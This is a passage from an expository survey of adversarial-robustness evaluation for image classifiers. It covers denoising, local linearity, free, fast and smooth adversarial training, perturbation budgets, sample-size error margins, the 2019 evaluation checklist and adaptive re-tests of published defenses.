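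The re-test gives little evidence that the denoising blocks themselves improve robustness. In the original random-target tests, they added 3.2 to 3.8 percentage points. Under the untargeted attack, they added 1.2 points at 16/255, and at 4/255 the denoising network scored 0.8 points below plain adversarial training. The two untargeted differences amount to 12 and 8 images, too few to show which network is better.

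### How the regularizer works

During training, Qin and colleagues search for the change at which the loss departs furthest from the gradient's prediction, instead of the change that raises the loss most. The size of that departure is γ, the measure of bumpiness introduced in the account of logit pairing. It limits how much an attacker can gain, because every allowed change δ satisfies

$$\left|L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-L(\theta,x,y)\right| \;\le\; \left|\delta^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right| + \gamma(\epsilon,x)$$

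The first term on the right is the change in loss that the gradient predicts. Suppose the loss on the original image is 0.2, the gradient predicts a rise of at most 0.3 anywhere in the budget, and γ is 0.1. The loss then cannot exceed 0.6, so the correct label has a probability of at least about 55% and no attack within the budget can change the prediction.

Training adds a penalty for each term to the loss on the original image:

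$$L(\theta,x,y) + \lambda\,\gamma(\epsilon,x) + \mu\left|\delta_{*}^{\top}\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\right|$$

Here δ\* is the change for which the gradient's prediction is least accurate, and λ and μ are weights. Finding δ\* requires a separate gradient search, so training only estimates γ and the bound does not guarantee robustness in practice.

Qin and colleagues' method needs fewer attack steps during training than adversarial training does, because it directly penalizes the irregular loss surfaces that make short attacks unreliable. When the training attack used only two steps on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the network trained with their regularizer kept 44.5% accuracy under their strongest attack, while the adversarially trained network fell to 0%. Two steps were also enough on ImageNet at 4/255, where training took 7 hours on 128 of Google's TPU cores, compared with 36 hours for 30-step adversarial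 training. At 16/255 the method needed ten steps, and accuracy on unchanged images was 21.5 points lower than at 4/255.

### When a measure stops telling networks apart

At 4/255, random-target attacks succeeded almost equally often against the local linearity network and the denoising network, but the local linearity network kept 8.1 points more accuracy under untargeted attack.

A further experiment shows that the random-target measure can also be misleading. Qin and colleagues trained a version of their network at 4/255 with the γ penalty but without the gradient penalty. It kept 41.3% accuracy under untargeted attack, the second highest of the four networks at this budget, though only slightly above adversarial training. Random-target attacks succeeded on 1.9% of images, the highest rate of the four, so a test using only random targets would have ranked it last.

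Untargeted accuracy has a similar problem at 16/255, where all three networks scored between 6.1% and 7.5%. A test can't distinguish between networks if the attack almost always succeeds or almost always fails. Random targets at 16/255 and untargeted attacks at 4/255 both avoid these extremes, which may be partly why researchers who switched to untargeted attacks also chose smaller budgets. Shafahi and colleagues attribute the smaller budgets to the difficulty of defending against untargeted attacks.

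### Is 16/255 too large?

Qin and colleagues gave a different argument for smaller budgets. They wrote that adversarial changes should by definition be invisible to people, and that changes at 16/255 no longer are. Their attacked images seemed to contain parts of objects from other classes. In a photograph labeled "bobsled", the attack had removed the curb beside the track and added faint shapes to the white background. They offered this as a hypothesis based on looking at the images, and called for a debate about what robustness on ImageNet should mean.

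The faint object parts they saw may depend on the network as well as the budget. Shafahi and colleagues attacked adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks with a budget of 30/255 and found that the resulting images looked like the wrong class. Qin and colleagues noted that attacks on a network with gradient masking tend to look like random noise. The object parts may therefore be partly a sign of successful training, since the attacker had to produce something recognizable to fool the network.

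A weaker standard than invisibility is that the change should not alter what a person would call the image. Addepalli, Jain and Sriramanan (2022) adopt this standard in *Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds*. They point out that real attackers are not limited to small changes, so a defense should also withstand visible changes that leave the image's meaning intact. They trained networks on CIFAR-10 for budgets as large as 16/255 and reported better results than earlier methods at both 16/255 and 8/255.

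Their work also shows the main difficulty with large budgets, which is that an attack changes the label a person would give to some images but not others. The usual definition of robust accuracy always requires the original label, so it counts a network as wrong when it agrees with a person about a changed image. Addepalli and colleagues therefore train the network to match human judgment on attacked images. It is unclear how far their experience applies to ImageNet, because CIFAR-10 images are only 32 by 32 pixels and have much less detail.

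Experiments with human viewers give some idea of how large a perturbation can be before people misclassify images too. In *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023) began with perturbations of up to 32/255, twice the disputed budget. They showed people ImageNet photographs very briefly and asked them to choose between the true class and the attack's target class. People made more errors than on control images, which carried the same perturbation turned upside down. In a version with cats and dogs and no time limit, people chose the wrong animal for 13.5% of attacked images and 8.9% of controls. Most networks fail completely at this budget.

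Smaller perturbations also had an effect. In three further experiments, each with almost 400 participants, Veerabadran and colleagues showed two altered versions of one photograph and asked which looked more like a particular class, such as a cat. Budgets ranged from 2/255 to 16/255, and viewing time was unlimited. People chose the version that the networks favored roughly 3 to 7 percentage points more often than chance, on average, and the effect grew with the budget. Participants had to pick one of the two versions even if neither looked like a cat, so the result does not mean that anyone mistook the photograph for one.

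Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, asked more directly whether people notice changes to an image. Viewers almost always missed the smallest perturbations but noticed larger ones fairly often, apparently including 4/255 and 8/255. Redgrave and Czajka conclude that robustness at very small budgets deserves more attention.

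The evidence suggests that Qin and colleagues were right about visibility, but if the attack has to be invisible, 4/255 may also be too large. If the attack only has to preserve the label, 16/255 looks defensible for broad categories such as cats and dogs. It is less certain for fine distinctions, because a change of 16 levels might well blur the markings that separate two breeds of dog, and the experiments with cats and dogs did not test this. The better argument for 4/255 is practical, since networks differ measurably at that size and are still far from solving the problem. The poor results at 16/255 are still valid for the threat model that the earlier defenses used.

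### Free and fast adversarial training

The amount of computation adversarial training required also held back progress on ImageNet, because each step of the training attack needs a separate gradient. Shafahi and colleagues used the same backward pass to compute the gradients for the weights and the image, then updated both at once. To let the attack build up over several steps, they trained on each batch *m* times in a row and divided the number of passes through the data by *m*. This kept the total computation close to that of ordinary training, so they called the method "free" adversarial training.

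With a budget of 2/255, a ResNet-50 kept 36.3% accuracy under a 100-step untargeted attack at *m* = 2, 43.4% at *m* = 4 and 40.0% at *m* = 8. More repeats lowered accuracy on unchanged images, from 71.2% at *m* = 2 to 58.1% at *m* = 8. Training took about two days on four GPUs, whereas Xie and colleagues had used 128 GPUs.

At 4/255, free training with *m* = 4 gave 31.8% robust accuracy. Conventional adversarial training with a two-step attack reached 36.3% but took about three and a half times as long. Free training with a larger network, ResNet-152, closed most of this gap, reaching 36.0%. Shafahi and colleagues noted that robust training became difficult when the perturbation budget was large.

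In *Fast is better than free*, Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020) returned to one-step training, which had failed badly in 2016. They started each training attack from a random point within the budget, took one gradient step of 1.25ε, and moved any value outside the budget back to its edge. The resulting ImageNet ResNet-50 kept 43.4% accuracy at 2/255 and 30.2% at 4/255 against a 50-step untargeted attack with ten restarts. Their own run of free training scored 43.3% and 31.1% in the same test.

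The random start resembles the one Tramèr and colleagues used in 2017, but in that version the random move and the gradient move each used half the budget. The two moves either added up to the whole budget or cancelled out, so the final change to any pixel value was always −ε, 0 or ε. Wong and colleagues suggest that because such training images leave out the changes in between, networks learn to resist only a narrow set of attacks.

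Their version could also fail. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a training step of 10/255 gave 46.1% accuracy under a 50-step attack. A step of 16/255 gave 0%, as did starting from the original image with a step of 8/255. Wong and colleagues call this failure catastrophic overfitting, in which robustness to multi-step attacks suddenly collapses during training. Stopping training early rescued some of the failed runs. Catastrophic overfitting may also help explain why Qin and colleagues got 0% from one-step and two-step adversarial training on the same dataset at the same budget.

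Given this history, a good score for one-step training needs more support than a single attack. Wong and colleagues computed the exact robustness of small MNIST networks at a budget of 0.1, or 25.5/255. The network with one-step training had a true robust accuracy of 96.8%, only 0.7 points below the 97.5% measured under attack. This exact computation is too slow for networks trained on larger datasets, so the ImageNet figures are still upper limits. However, the ten restarts lowered them by at most 0.1 points from a single run.

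Fast training took 12 hours on four GPUs, compared with 52 hours for free training on the same machine. Part of the speedup came from general techniques, such as lower-precision arithmetic and starting with smaller images. At 4/255, however, fast training reached only 55.5% accuracy on unchanged images, about five points lower than free training.

### Smooth activations and larger networks

Cihang Xie, the lead researcher on feature denoising, also moved to 4/255. In *Smooth Adversarial Training* (2020), Xie, Tan and colleagues used one-step training with a random start and examined the network's activation function, which transforms each unit's output. The usual choice, ReLU, replaces negative values with zero, so its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at zero. Adversarial training uses gradients both to find the attack and to update the weights, and Xie and colleagues suspected that this jump made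 both sets of gradients less useful.

Replacing ReLU with a smooth function called SILU raised a ResNet-50's accuracy under a 200-step attack at 4/255 from 33.0% to 42.3%. Accuracy on unchanged images also rose slightly, from 68.8% to 69.7%. In a separate experiment, keeping ReLU in the network and using smooth gradients only during training raised accuracy under attack to 36.9%. That gain must come from better training, because the finished network still used ReLU.

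Smooth adversarial training achieved its best result, 58.6%, with a much larger network, EfficientNet-L1. The paper reported this as an improvement of 11.6 points over the 47.0% of Qin and colleagues. Most of that difference probably comes from the larger network. With a ResNet-152, the same depth that Qin and colleagues had used, smooth adversarial training scored 46.0%. The attacks also differed, since Qin and colleagues used 20 random starts and a different loss.

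The table collects the main untargeted results at the two smaller budgets.

| Budget | Training method | Network | No attack | Attack used in test | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | Free | ResNet-50 | 64.4% | 100 steps | 43.4% |
| 2/255 | Fast | ResNet-50 | 60.9% | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 43.4% |
| 4/255 | Free | ResNet-50 | 60.2% | 100 steps | 31.8% |
| 4/255 | Fast | ResNet-50 | 55.5% | 50 steps, 10 restarts | 30.2% |
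| 4/255 | Smooth | ResNet-50 | 69.7% | 200 steps | 42.3% |
| 4/255 | Free | ResNet-152 | 64.4% | 100 steps | 36.0% |
| 4/255 | 30-step adversarial training | ResNet-152 | 69.2% | 200 steps, 20 starts | 39.7% |
| 4/255 | Local linearity | ResNet-152 | 72.7% | 200 steps, 20 starts | 47.0% |
| 4/255 | Smooth | ResNet-152 | 73.9% | 200 steps | 46.0% |
| 4/255 | Smooth | EfficientNet-L1 | 82.2% | 200 steps | 58.6% |

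The number of attack steps mattered much less at these budgets than it had at 16/255. Going from 10 to 100 steps lowered the free ResNet-50's accuracy at 4/255 by only 1.0 point, while the plain ResNet-152 of Xie and colleagues had lost 10.8 points at 16/255 under random-target attacks. One reason is that at 4/255 the far edge of the allowed range is at most eight levels from a random start, so ten steps of one level can always reach it, but five may not. Xie, Tan and colleagues measured 48.7% accuracy for their smooth ResNet-50 after five steps, 43.7% after ten and 42.3% after 200.

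### Results at different budgets do not form one ranking

Three of the best-known results from this period are nearly equal but were measured under different attacks. The denoising network kept 42.6% accuracy against attacks with random targets at 16/255, free training kept 43.4% against untargeted attacks at 2/255, and the smooth ResNet-50 kept 42.3% against untargeted attacks at 4/255.

A reader of the abstracts alone could easily have missed the change in budget. In their abstract, Shafahi and colleagues report that their ImageNet network "maintains 40% accuracy against PGD attacks", and the abstract of *Smooth Adversarial Training* gives 42.3% and 58.6%, but neither gives the budget. Qin and colleagues and Wong and colleagues do state their budgets in their abstracts.

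Results at different budgets can still be compared in one direction, because true robust accuracy cannot rise with the budget. If the smooth ResNet-50's true accuracy at 4/255 is close to the measured 42.3%, its accuracy at 2/255 must be at least about that high. The network from free training scored 43.4% at 2/255, so it could score anything from 0% to 43.4% at 4/255.

A good result at a small budget does not imply any robustness at a large one. When Xie, Tan and colleagues raised the budget from 4/255 to 8/255, the accuracy of their smooth ResNet-50 fell by more than 25 points, and at 16/255 it fell to zero. The denoising network's 7.5% at 16/255 is therefore the better result at that budget, even though it is much lower than the smooth ResNet-50's 42.3% at 4/255.

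Qin and colleagues tested three networks at 16/255 and three others, trained for the smaller budget, at 4/255. The rise from 7.5% to 38.9% for denoising therefore reflects both an easier test and training suited to it. This training also gave higher accuracy on unchanged images.

### Accuracy as a curve

Dong and colleagues proposed to avoid the choice of a single budget by plotting accuracy against all of them. For each image, they search for the smallest budget at which the attack causes an error. If ε*ᵢ* is that budget for image *i*, and zero for an image that the network already gets wrong, accuracy at any budget ε is

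$$\mathrm{Acc}_A(\epsilon)=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\left[\epsilon_i>\epsilon\right]$$

Suppose five images have smallest budgets of 0, 1, 3, 6 and 20 pixel levels. The network is 80% accurate without an attack, 60% at 2/255, 40% at 4/255 and 20% at 16/255. One search per image gives the whole curve of accuracy against budget, so readers can compare two networks at any budget they think is reasonable.

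The accuracy curves of two defenses can cross as the perturbation budget grows. On CIFAR-10, Dong and colleagues compared ordinary PGD adversarial training with TRADES, a training method that balances accuracy on unchanged images against robustness. At 8/255, under a 20-step untargeted attack, TRADES had 56.8% accuracy and PGD training had 48.3%. TRADES was still ahead at a budget of 0.05 (about 13/255) but behind at 0.15 (about 38/255). A paper that reported only one of these budgets could therefore have ranked either method first.

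The ImageNet comparison covered eight networks, including Xie and colleagues' denoising network and versions of logit pairing and ensemble adversarial training. The denoising network did best under untargeted white-box attacks. This is compatible with its 7.5% in the re-test, because the other networks were weaker still.

A second type of curve shows accuracy against the number of attack steps at a fixed budget. Dong and colleagues regard a network that fails after 100 steps as more resistant than one that fails after ten, even if both end at 0% accuracy. This is reasonable if attackers have limited computing power, but only the end of the curve matters for an attacker who can wait. The early part can then be misleading, as it was for logit pairing.

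Once an image fails at some budget, the budget curve counts it as failing at every larger one, so the curve can never rise. That is correct as a statement about the network, but it hides one of the warning signs of a faulty attack, which is accuracy that rises with the budget.

The accuracy of a curve also depends on the strength of the attack used to measure it. Dong and colleagues used 20 steps at each budget, with no restarts. Qin and colleagues tested what appear to be the same two CIFAR-10 networks at 8/255 with their multi-targeted attack, and measured 52.6% for TRADES and 44.5% for PGD training. Both figures are about four points lower than on the curves. The two networks kept the same order at this budget, but an error of that size could reverse their order near a point where the curves cross.

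## Evaluations on 1,000 images

The re-test in which the denoising network scored 7.5% used 1,000 images, or 2% of the validation set. *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* gives the computation required as the reason. With 200 steps and 20 random starts, the untargeted attack needs up to 4,000 gradients per image, or 4 million for 1,000 images and 200 million for all 50,000. A multi-targeted attack with the same settings would need up to 999 times as many, which helps explain why Qin and colleagues expected one to take days even on 50 GPUs.

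A small random sample is as likely to make a defense look worse as better. But choosing images based on how well a network classifies them can inflate the results, no matter how many images are used.

### Sample sizes in the main tests

| Test | Images | How the testers chose them |
|---|---|---|
| Kurakin and colleagues, 2016 | 50,000 | Whole validation set |
| Athalye and colleagues, 2018 | 1,000 | At random |
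| Xie and colleagues, 2018 | 50,000 | Whole validation set |
| Qin and colleagues, 2019 | 1,000 | First 1,000 |
| Dong and colleagues, 2019 | 1,000 | At random |
| First AutoAttack tests, 2020 | 1,000 | From the validation set |
| RobustBench, 2020 onward | 5,000 | At random, then fixed |

AutoAttack is a fixed combination of four attacks, and RobustBench is a public leaderboard that uses it to test submitted models. Croce and colleagues, who run the leaderboard, considered it infeasible to run computationally demanding attacks on all 50,000 images. They drew 5,000 at random and published the list so that everyone tests on the same ones. For a ResNet-18, a small network, the evaluation took 1.6 hours on one GPU. More robust networks take longer because AutoAttack stops attacking an image once the network misclassifies it. The leaderboard is still in use; *VanillaBench* (2026) takes its 30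 robust ImageNet models from it.

### The margin of error

Suppose a share *p* of all images would survive an attack, and a tester draws *n* of them at random. The standard error measures how far the result typically lands from *p*:

$$\mathrm{SE}=\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

About 95% of samples give a result within 1.96 standard errors of *p*. The local linearity network scored 47.0% at 4/255. With 1,000 images, the standard error of that result is √(0.47 × 0.53 / 1,000), or 1.6 percentage points, so the margin is 3.1 points either way.

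| Images | Margin at 47% accuracy | Margin at 7.5% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | ±1.6 points |
| 5,000 | ±1.4 points | ±0.7 points |
| 50,000 | ±0.4 points | ±0.2 points |

Halving the margin of error requires four times as many images. The margin in the last row assumes that the validation set is itself a sample from a larger population of similar photographs, but testing all 50,000 images leaves no sampling error in the accuracy on those images alone.

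The formula fails near zero, where it gives a margin of error of almost zero. If none of 1,000 random images survives an attack, the true share of survivors could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate a sample of 1,000 would contain no survivors about 5% of the time. That is precise enough to show that a defense has failed, as Athalye and colleagues did for two ImageNet defenses, but less useful for ranking defenses that nearly always resist. The random-target success rates of 0.4% and 0.5% at 4/255 come from four and five images, and four successes in 1,000 are compatible with a true rate from 0.1% to 1%.

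These margins do not account for the possibility that a better attack would have found more errors. The denoising network's 42.6% has a margin of only 0.4 points, but the untargeted test on 1,000 images was far more informative about resistance to an attacker who accepts any error.

Repeating an attack on the same images does not measure sampling error. Croce and colleagues ran AutoAttack on the ResNet-18 with four random seeds and found an accuracy of 25.31%, with a standard deviation of 0.01 points, or about half an image. The standard error from the choice of 5,000 images is about 0.6 points, roughly 60 times larger. Reporting only the variation between seeds would make the result look much more precise than it was.

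### The same network on different images

Accuracy on unchanged images shows the effect of the sample most clearly because no attack is involved. Three groups measured it for Xie and colleagues' denoising network, and two also measured it for the version without denoising.

| Images | Without denoising | With denoising | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 50,000 (Xie and colleagues) | 62.3% | 65.3% | 3.0 points |
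| First 1,000 (Qin and colleagues) | 64.1% | 66.8% | 2.7 points |
| Random 1,000 (Dong and colleagues) | | 64.3% | |

With 1,000 images, the margin of error around 65.3% is about 3 points. The results from the two smaller samples, 1.5 points higher and 1.0 point lower, both fall within it. Some of the difference could come from how each group resized and cropped the images, but this effect is probably small, because Croce and colleagues found that changing software versions moved a model's clean accuracy by at most 0.16 points.

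Taking the first 1,000 images is riskier than drawing them at random because the files may be sorted by class. The first 1,000 would then cover only 20 of the 1,000 classes, and the usual margin of error would not apply. The clean accuracies above are close to the full-set figures, so the samples were probably not limited to 20 classes.

A sample of images that is slightly easier to classify without an attack may not be easier under attack. An adversarially trained ResNet-50 from the Robustness software library appears in both the AutoAttack paper and RobustBench, apparently with the same weights. The AutoAttack paper reports 63.4% clean accuracy and 27.6% robust accuracy at 4/255 on 1,000 images, while RobustBench lists 62.56% and 29.22% on 5,000. The smaller sample gave higher clean accuracy but lower robust accuracy, and both differences are well within the margin of error.

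### Two networks on the same images

On the first 1,000 images, the networks with and without denoising both scored higher than on the full set, by 1.5 and 1.8 points, while the gap between them moved by only 0.3. An easy sample tends to help every network, so much of the luck cancels when testers compare networks on the same images. The standard error of the difference is

$$\mathrm{SE}_{\text{difference}}=\sqrt{\frac{d-\Delta^2}{n}}$$

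where Δ is the difference in accuracy and *d* is the share of images on which exactly one of the two networks is right. The more the networks agree, the smaller *d* becomes and the more precise the comparison.

The published accuracies limit *d* but do not determine it. The table shows the margin for two of Qin and colleagues' comparisons under untargeted attack, in three cases each. In the first, the better network is right on every image that the other gets right. In the second, whether one network is right on an image is unrelated to whether the other is, which gives about the same margin as two separate samples. In the third, the networks are never right on the same image.

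| Comparison on 1,000 images | Lead | Most overlap | Unrelated | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local linearity over adversarial training, 4/255 | 7.3 points | ±1.6 | ±4.3 | ±5.8 |
| Denoising over adversarial training, 16/255 | 1.2 points | ±0.7 | ±2.2 | ±2.3 |

The 7.3-point lead is larger than the margin even in the worst case, so sampling error is not a plausible explanation for it. The 1.2-point lead is larger than the margin only if the two networks disagreed on at most 36 images. Under attack, the denoising network got 75 images right and the plain one 63, so at least 51 of the plain network's 63 would have to be among the denoising network's 75. That is possible, but the lead is not established without the results for individual images.

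The original evidence for denoising was much more precise. Its 3.4-point gain under the 2,000-step random-target attack came from 50,000 images, which gives a margin of error of about 0.6 points even if the networks' successes were unrelated. In the re-test at 4/255, denoising scored 0.8 points lower than plain adversarial training, with a margin of up to about 4.3 points on the same assumption. A true gain of 3.4 points would be 4.2 points from that result, just within the margin, so the re-test neither confirmed the benefit nor ruled it out.

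Training is another source of chance variation. Two networks trained the same way from different random starts will not score exactly the same, however large the test set. Xie and colleagues trained an ordinary ResNet-152 three times, and its clean accuracy varied by less than 0.1 points. The accuracy of adversarially trained networks may well vary more.

Even 5,000 images are too few to rank closely matched models reliably. In a RobustBench leaderboard with entries up to 2024, Croce and colleagues list the top two ImageNet models at 59.68% and 59.56%, a difference of six images. Testing every entry on the same images helps, but this lead would be statistically significant only if the two models disagreed on fewer than ten images.

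### Choosing images that raise the figures

The simplest way to select images is to keep only those that a network classifies correctly before the attack. This roughly amounts to dividing accuracy under attack by clean accuracy.

| Network | Accuracy on all images | Accuracy on initially correct images |
|---|---|---|
| Local linearity, 4/255 | 47.0% | 64.6% |
| Adversarial training, 4/255 | 39.7% | 57.4% |
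| Denoising, 16/255 | 7.5% | 11.2% |
| Adversarial training, 16/255 | 6.3% | 9.8% |
| Local linearity, 16/255 | 6.1% | 11.9% |

The local linearity network at 16/255 moves from last of three to first when the count includes only images each network classified correctly before the attack, because it got far fewer images right to begin with. Counting all images and counting only those are both legitimate, since the second method isolates the damage done by the attack, but results from the two methods cannot go in the same ranking.

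Some early results came from selected images. A defense that randomly resizes and pads each image was tested on 5,000 validation images, all of which had been classified correctly beforehand. This selection raised its reported accuracy relative to tests on all images, but it cannot explain why the defense's accuracy later fell to 0% when Athalye and colleagues tested it. The 2017 NIPS competition also used easy images, which raised every entry's accuracy in a similar way.

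A less obvious selection would favor images that are hard to attack. In *Defense-friendly Images in Adversarial Attacks* (2020), Pestana, Liu and colleagues collected more than 15,000 images that resisted attacks on ordinary networks, and compared a resistant set with a set of easily perturbed images. The table shows their results for Inception v3 under PGD with a budget of 0.02, or about 5/255. BaRT applies a random series of transformations, such as blurring and JPEG compression, to each image before classification. ResUpNet is designed to restore the image's original brightness values.

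| Defense | Easily perturbed images | Resistant images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 64.5% |
| BaRT | 2.9% | 72.7% |
| ResUpNet | 0% | 87.1% |

The choice of images affected scores here far more than the choice of defense. The network scored much higher on the resistant images with no defense than it did on the others with either defense. But the two sets were chosen to be opposites, and a random sample would contain both kinds. Pestana and colleagues propose measuring how many resistant images a test set contains, so that readers can tell when it inflates a defense's score.

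Many of these images probably resisted only the attacks used to find them. Shafahi and colleagues measured 0.05% accuracy for an undefended network at 2/255, which would be about 25 images in the whole validation set. A stronger attack would therefore probably remove most of the advantage of a favorable sample.

There appears to be no documented case of an early ImageNet defense whose reported robustness was due to a sample of unusually resistant images. The one-step training of 2016 and feature denoising cannot have benefited from such a sample, because both research groups reported accuracy on all 50,000 validation images.

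## The 2019 evaluation checklist and attacks adapted to each defense

Testing on more images does not correct for a weak attack. In February 2018, Uesato and colleagues explained that relying on weak attacks can lead researchers to develop defenses that are not robust at all. A year later, Carlini and colleagues published a checklist of common mistakes in robustness tests. By 2020, nearly all new defenses came with some attempt at an attack adapted to the defense, but many of those attacks were still too weak.

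### Optimizing for the wrong quantity

A defense should lower its true adversarial risk, the error rate when every image gets the worst allowed change. Researchers can only measure the error rate under a particular attack. If they train against that attack, or keep whichever design scores best against it, they lower the measured rate. That rate can fall because the true risk fell or because the gap between the two grew, and the score alone doesn't show which. Uesato and colleagues therefore suggest that anyone assessing a new defense ask whether the attack would find adversarial examples if the defense had them.

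They expected the answer to be no for several published defenses, and tested them with stronger attacks. For defenses without usable gradients, they used SPSA, an older optimization method that needs only the network's outputs. It moves the image a small distance *c* in a random direction *v* and in the opposite direction, then compares the loss *J* at the two points. Averaging over *n* directions gives an estimated gradient:

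$$g=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{J(x+c\,v_i)-J(x-c\,v_i)}{2c}\,v_i$$

Each entry of *v* is +1 or −1. SPSA measures changes over a finite distance, so it can work on a defense that rounds or compresses the image, where the exact gradient is zero or undefined.

| Defense | Dataset and budget | Accuracy, original style of attack | Accuracy, new attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
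| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Gradient steps over many random choices |
| Guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD on the whole defense |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
| Adversarial training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The original "white-box" test of the guided denoiser, which had won the 2017 NIPS competition, used images built on the classifier without the denoiser. Uesato and colleagues broke the defense by running PGD on the denoiser and classifier as a single network, so they did not need a gradient-free attack. All three ImageNet defenses failed at 2/255, so an unreasonably large budget cannot explain the failures.

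Of the five defenses, only adversarial training held up. SPSA was less effective against it than PGD, and there were only 0.2% of images on which SPSA succeeded and PGD failed.

### What the checklist would have caught

Nine researchers wrote the checklist, including Kurakin and Goodfellow, who had helped develop adversarial logit pairing, and Athalye, who had helped break it. They sorted its items into severe flaws, common pitfalls and special cases.

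Failing to state a precise threat model is among the severe flaws, because without one no experiment could contradict the claim. An attack must also stay within the threat model to break the defense, though results outside it may be useful. By this standard, the 0.6% that Engstrom and colleagues measured broke the claim for the released logit-pairing network, but the 7.5% for feature denoising did not break that defense's claim, which covered only random targets. The checklist would not have corrected the two abstracts that omitted this restriction, because it does not say where a paper should state its threat model.

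Another item on the checklist is to use both targeted and untargeted attacks and to state which were used. Doing so would have exposed the weakness of feature denoising before publication, but Carlini and colleagues listed it as a special case. They included it because many untargeted attacks lower the network's confidence in the correct class, while targeted attacks raise its confidence in another, so one may succeed where the other gets stuck. They did not say which result a defense paper should emphasize.

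The 2019 checklist recommends plotting accuracy against perturbation size and extending the curve until accuracy reaches zero. An attack with no limit can replace the image with one from another class, so if it still fails on some images, the attack is faulty. This check would have caught the weak untargeted attack that Kurakin and colleagues used in 2016, which left an undefended network with about 26% accuracy however far they raised the budget in their tests. It would also have caught label leaking, where accuracy under attack was higher than accuracy on unchanged images.

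Carlini and colleagues advise doubling the number of attack steps and checking that the attack does not succeed more often. They write that on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, with perturbations of up to 8/255, white-box attacks with a step size of 1/255 generally converge in under 100 or 1,000 steps. They add that hardly any realistic attacker could run 100 steps but not 1,000. The ten-step test of logit pairing would probably have failed the doubling check, since accuracy fell considerably when Engstrom and colleagues used 100 steps instead of the evaluation code's default of 20. The evaluation of feature denoising would have passed, because accuracy barely changed between 1,000 and 2,000 steps.

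The advice on restarts now looks too weak. Carlini and colleagues report that at least ten random starting points had worked well in earlier research, but Mosbach and colleagues had already needed 10,000 to bring the accuracy of two MNIST defenses down to about 5%.

The checklist also asks testers to combine attacks image by image. If *f* is 1 when the network is right and 0 when it is wrong, then for a set of attacks 𝒜

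$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\min_{A\in\mathcal{A}} f(A(x_i)) \;\le\; \min_{A\in\mathcal{A}}\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} f(A(x_i))$$

Accuracy against several attacks can be measured per image, counting an image as broken if any attack breaks it, or per attack, reporting the accuracy under the single most effective attack. Suppose two attacks each break a different half of the images. Accuracy is 50% under either attack alone, but zero against an attacker who can try both. Kannan and colleagues reported the per-attack measure for logit pairing, while Xie and colleagues used the per-image measure in their transfer tests.

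Two more checklist items apply to feature denoising. Testers should not rely on the attack used in training, but feature denoising was both trained and tested with random-target PGD. Testers should also compare a new defense with the corrected results of older ones. The feature denoising abstract still cited logit pairing's original 27.9% months after the re-test, although the re-tested network was different from the one that produced that figure.

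Researchers followed the advice unevenly. *Towards Robust Image Classification Using Sequential Attention Models* (2019), published ten months after the checklist, trains its defense against random targets but also uses SPSA to check for gradient masking.

Carlini and colleagues warned that the items on their checklist are "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a complete evaluation, and advised readers to use the list to look for possible flaws rather than follow it mechanically. A worthless defense could satisfy every item, and some of the strongest known defenses, including the adversarial training of Mądry and colleagues, did not satisfy them all.

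### Thirteen defenses re-tested

The most important item on the list, an adaptive attack, is also the hardest to reduce to a rule. Athalye and colleagues define it as an attack built after the defense is completely specified, with full knowledge of it and limited only by the threat model. They compare it to a final evaluation on test data. If the designers then change the defense, they need a new adaptive attack.

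In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) examined how well researchers were adapting their attacks to each defense. They chose thirteen defenses from major machine learning conferences, twelve for images and one for speech recognition, and substantially weakened every one. Most of the image tests used CIFAR-10. Almost all of the original papers had included some kind of adaptive attack, and the new attacks were generally simpler than the original ones.

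Some evaluations had more than one fault. In seven cases, a better attack had to target the complete defense, including any processing before the classifier. Five used a loss function that did not properly represent the attacker's goal, and five used a poorly chosen optimization method or settings. Three defenses combined a new idea with adversarial training but trained against too weak an attack. One of these replaced the network's activation function. Its reported accuracy of 50.0% fell to 0.16%, far below what adversarial training achieves alone.

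The original evaluation of a 2019 defense that combined several deliberately different networks repeated the main mistake in the logit-pairing test. The attack took ten steps, each a tenth of the perturbation budget. The re-test used a budget of 0.01 (about 2.6/255) and strengthened the attack in stages.

| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Original, ten steps | 48% |
| Steps three times as large | 26% |
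| 50 steps | 20% |
| 250 steps | 10% |
| 250 steps, repeated three times | 7% |
| Adding an attack that starts from a misclassified image | 5% |
| Repeating the added attack | 0% |

The added attack starts from an image far from the original that the network misclassifies, and moves toward the original along the boundary between correct and incorrect classifications. This helped with the last few images, which PGD had failed to break.

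Tramèr and colleagues also described the convention on attack goals that the checklist had left out: "Most papers evaluate on whichever result is stronger". Attack papers use targeted attacks, because a successful targeted attack is also a successful untargeted one. Defense papers use untargeted attacks, because a defense that resists every possible error also resists any particular one. Kannan and colleagues and Xie and colleagues had instead reported only targeted results for their defenses, even though targeted attacks are easier to resist.

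### When the attack uses the wrong loss

One of the thirteen defenses shows how much can depend on the loss function. The network converts an image into a list of features, *g*(*x*), and every class *k* has a fixed center, *μ*ₖ, in the same space. The predicted class is the one with the nearest center. The designers used the negative distances as class scores and attacked them with cross-entropy:

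$$z_k(x)=-\|g(x)-\mu_k\|_2, \qquad L(\theta,x,y)=-\log\frac{e^{z_y(x)}}{\sum_k e^{z_k(x)}}$$

The highest score was typically near 0 and the others near −200. A wrong class then has a probability of about *e*⁻²⁰⁰, or 10⁻⁸⁷, which single-precision arithmetic rounds to zero. Because of this rounding problem, described earlier, the cross-entropy gradient becomes exactly zero and the attack has no direction to follow.

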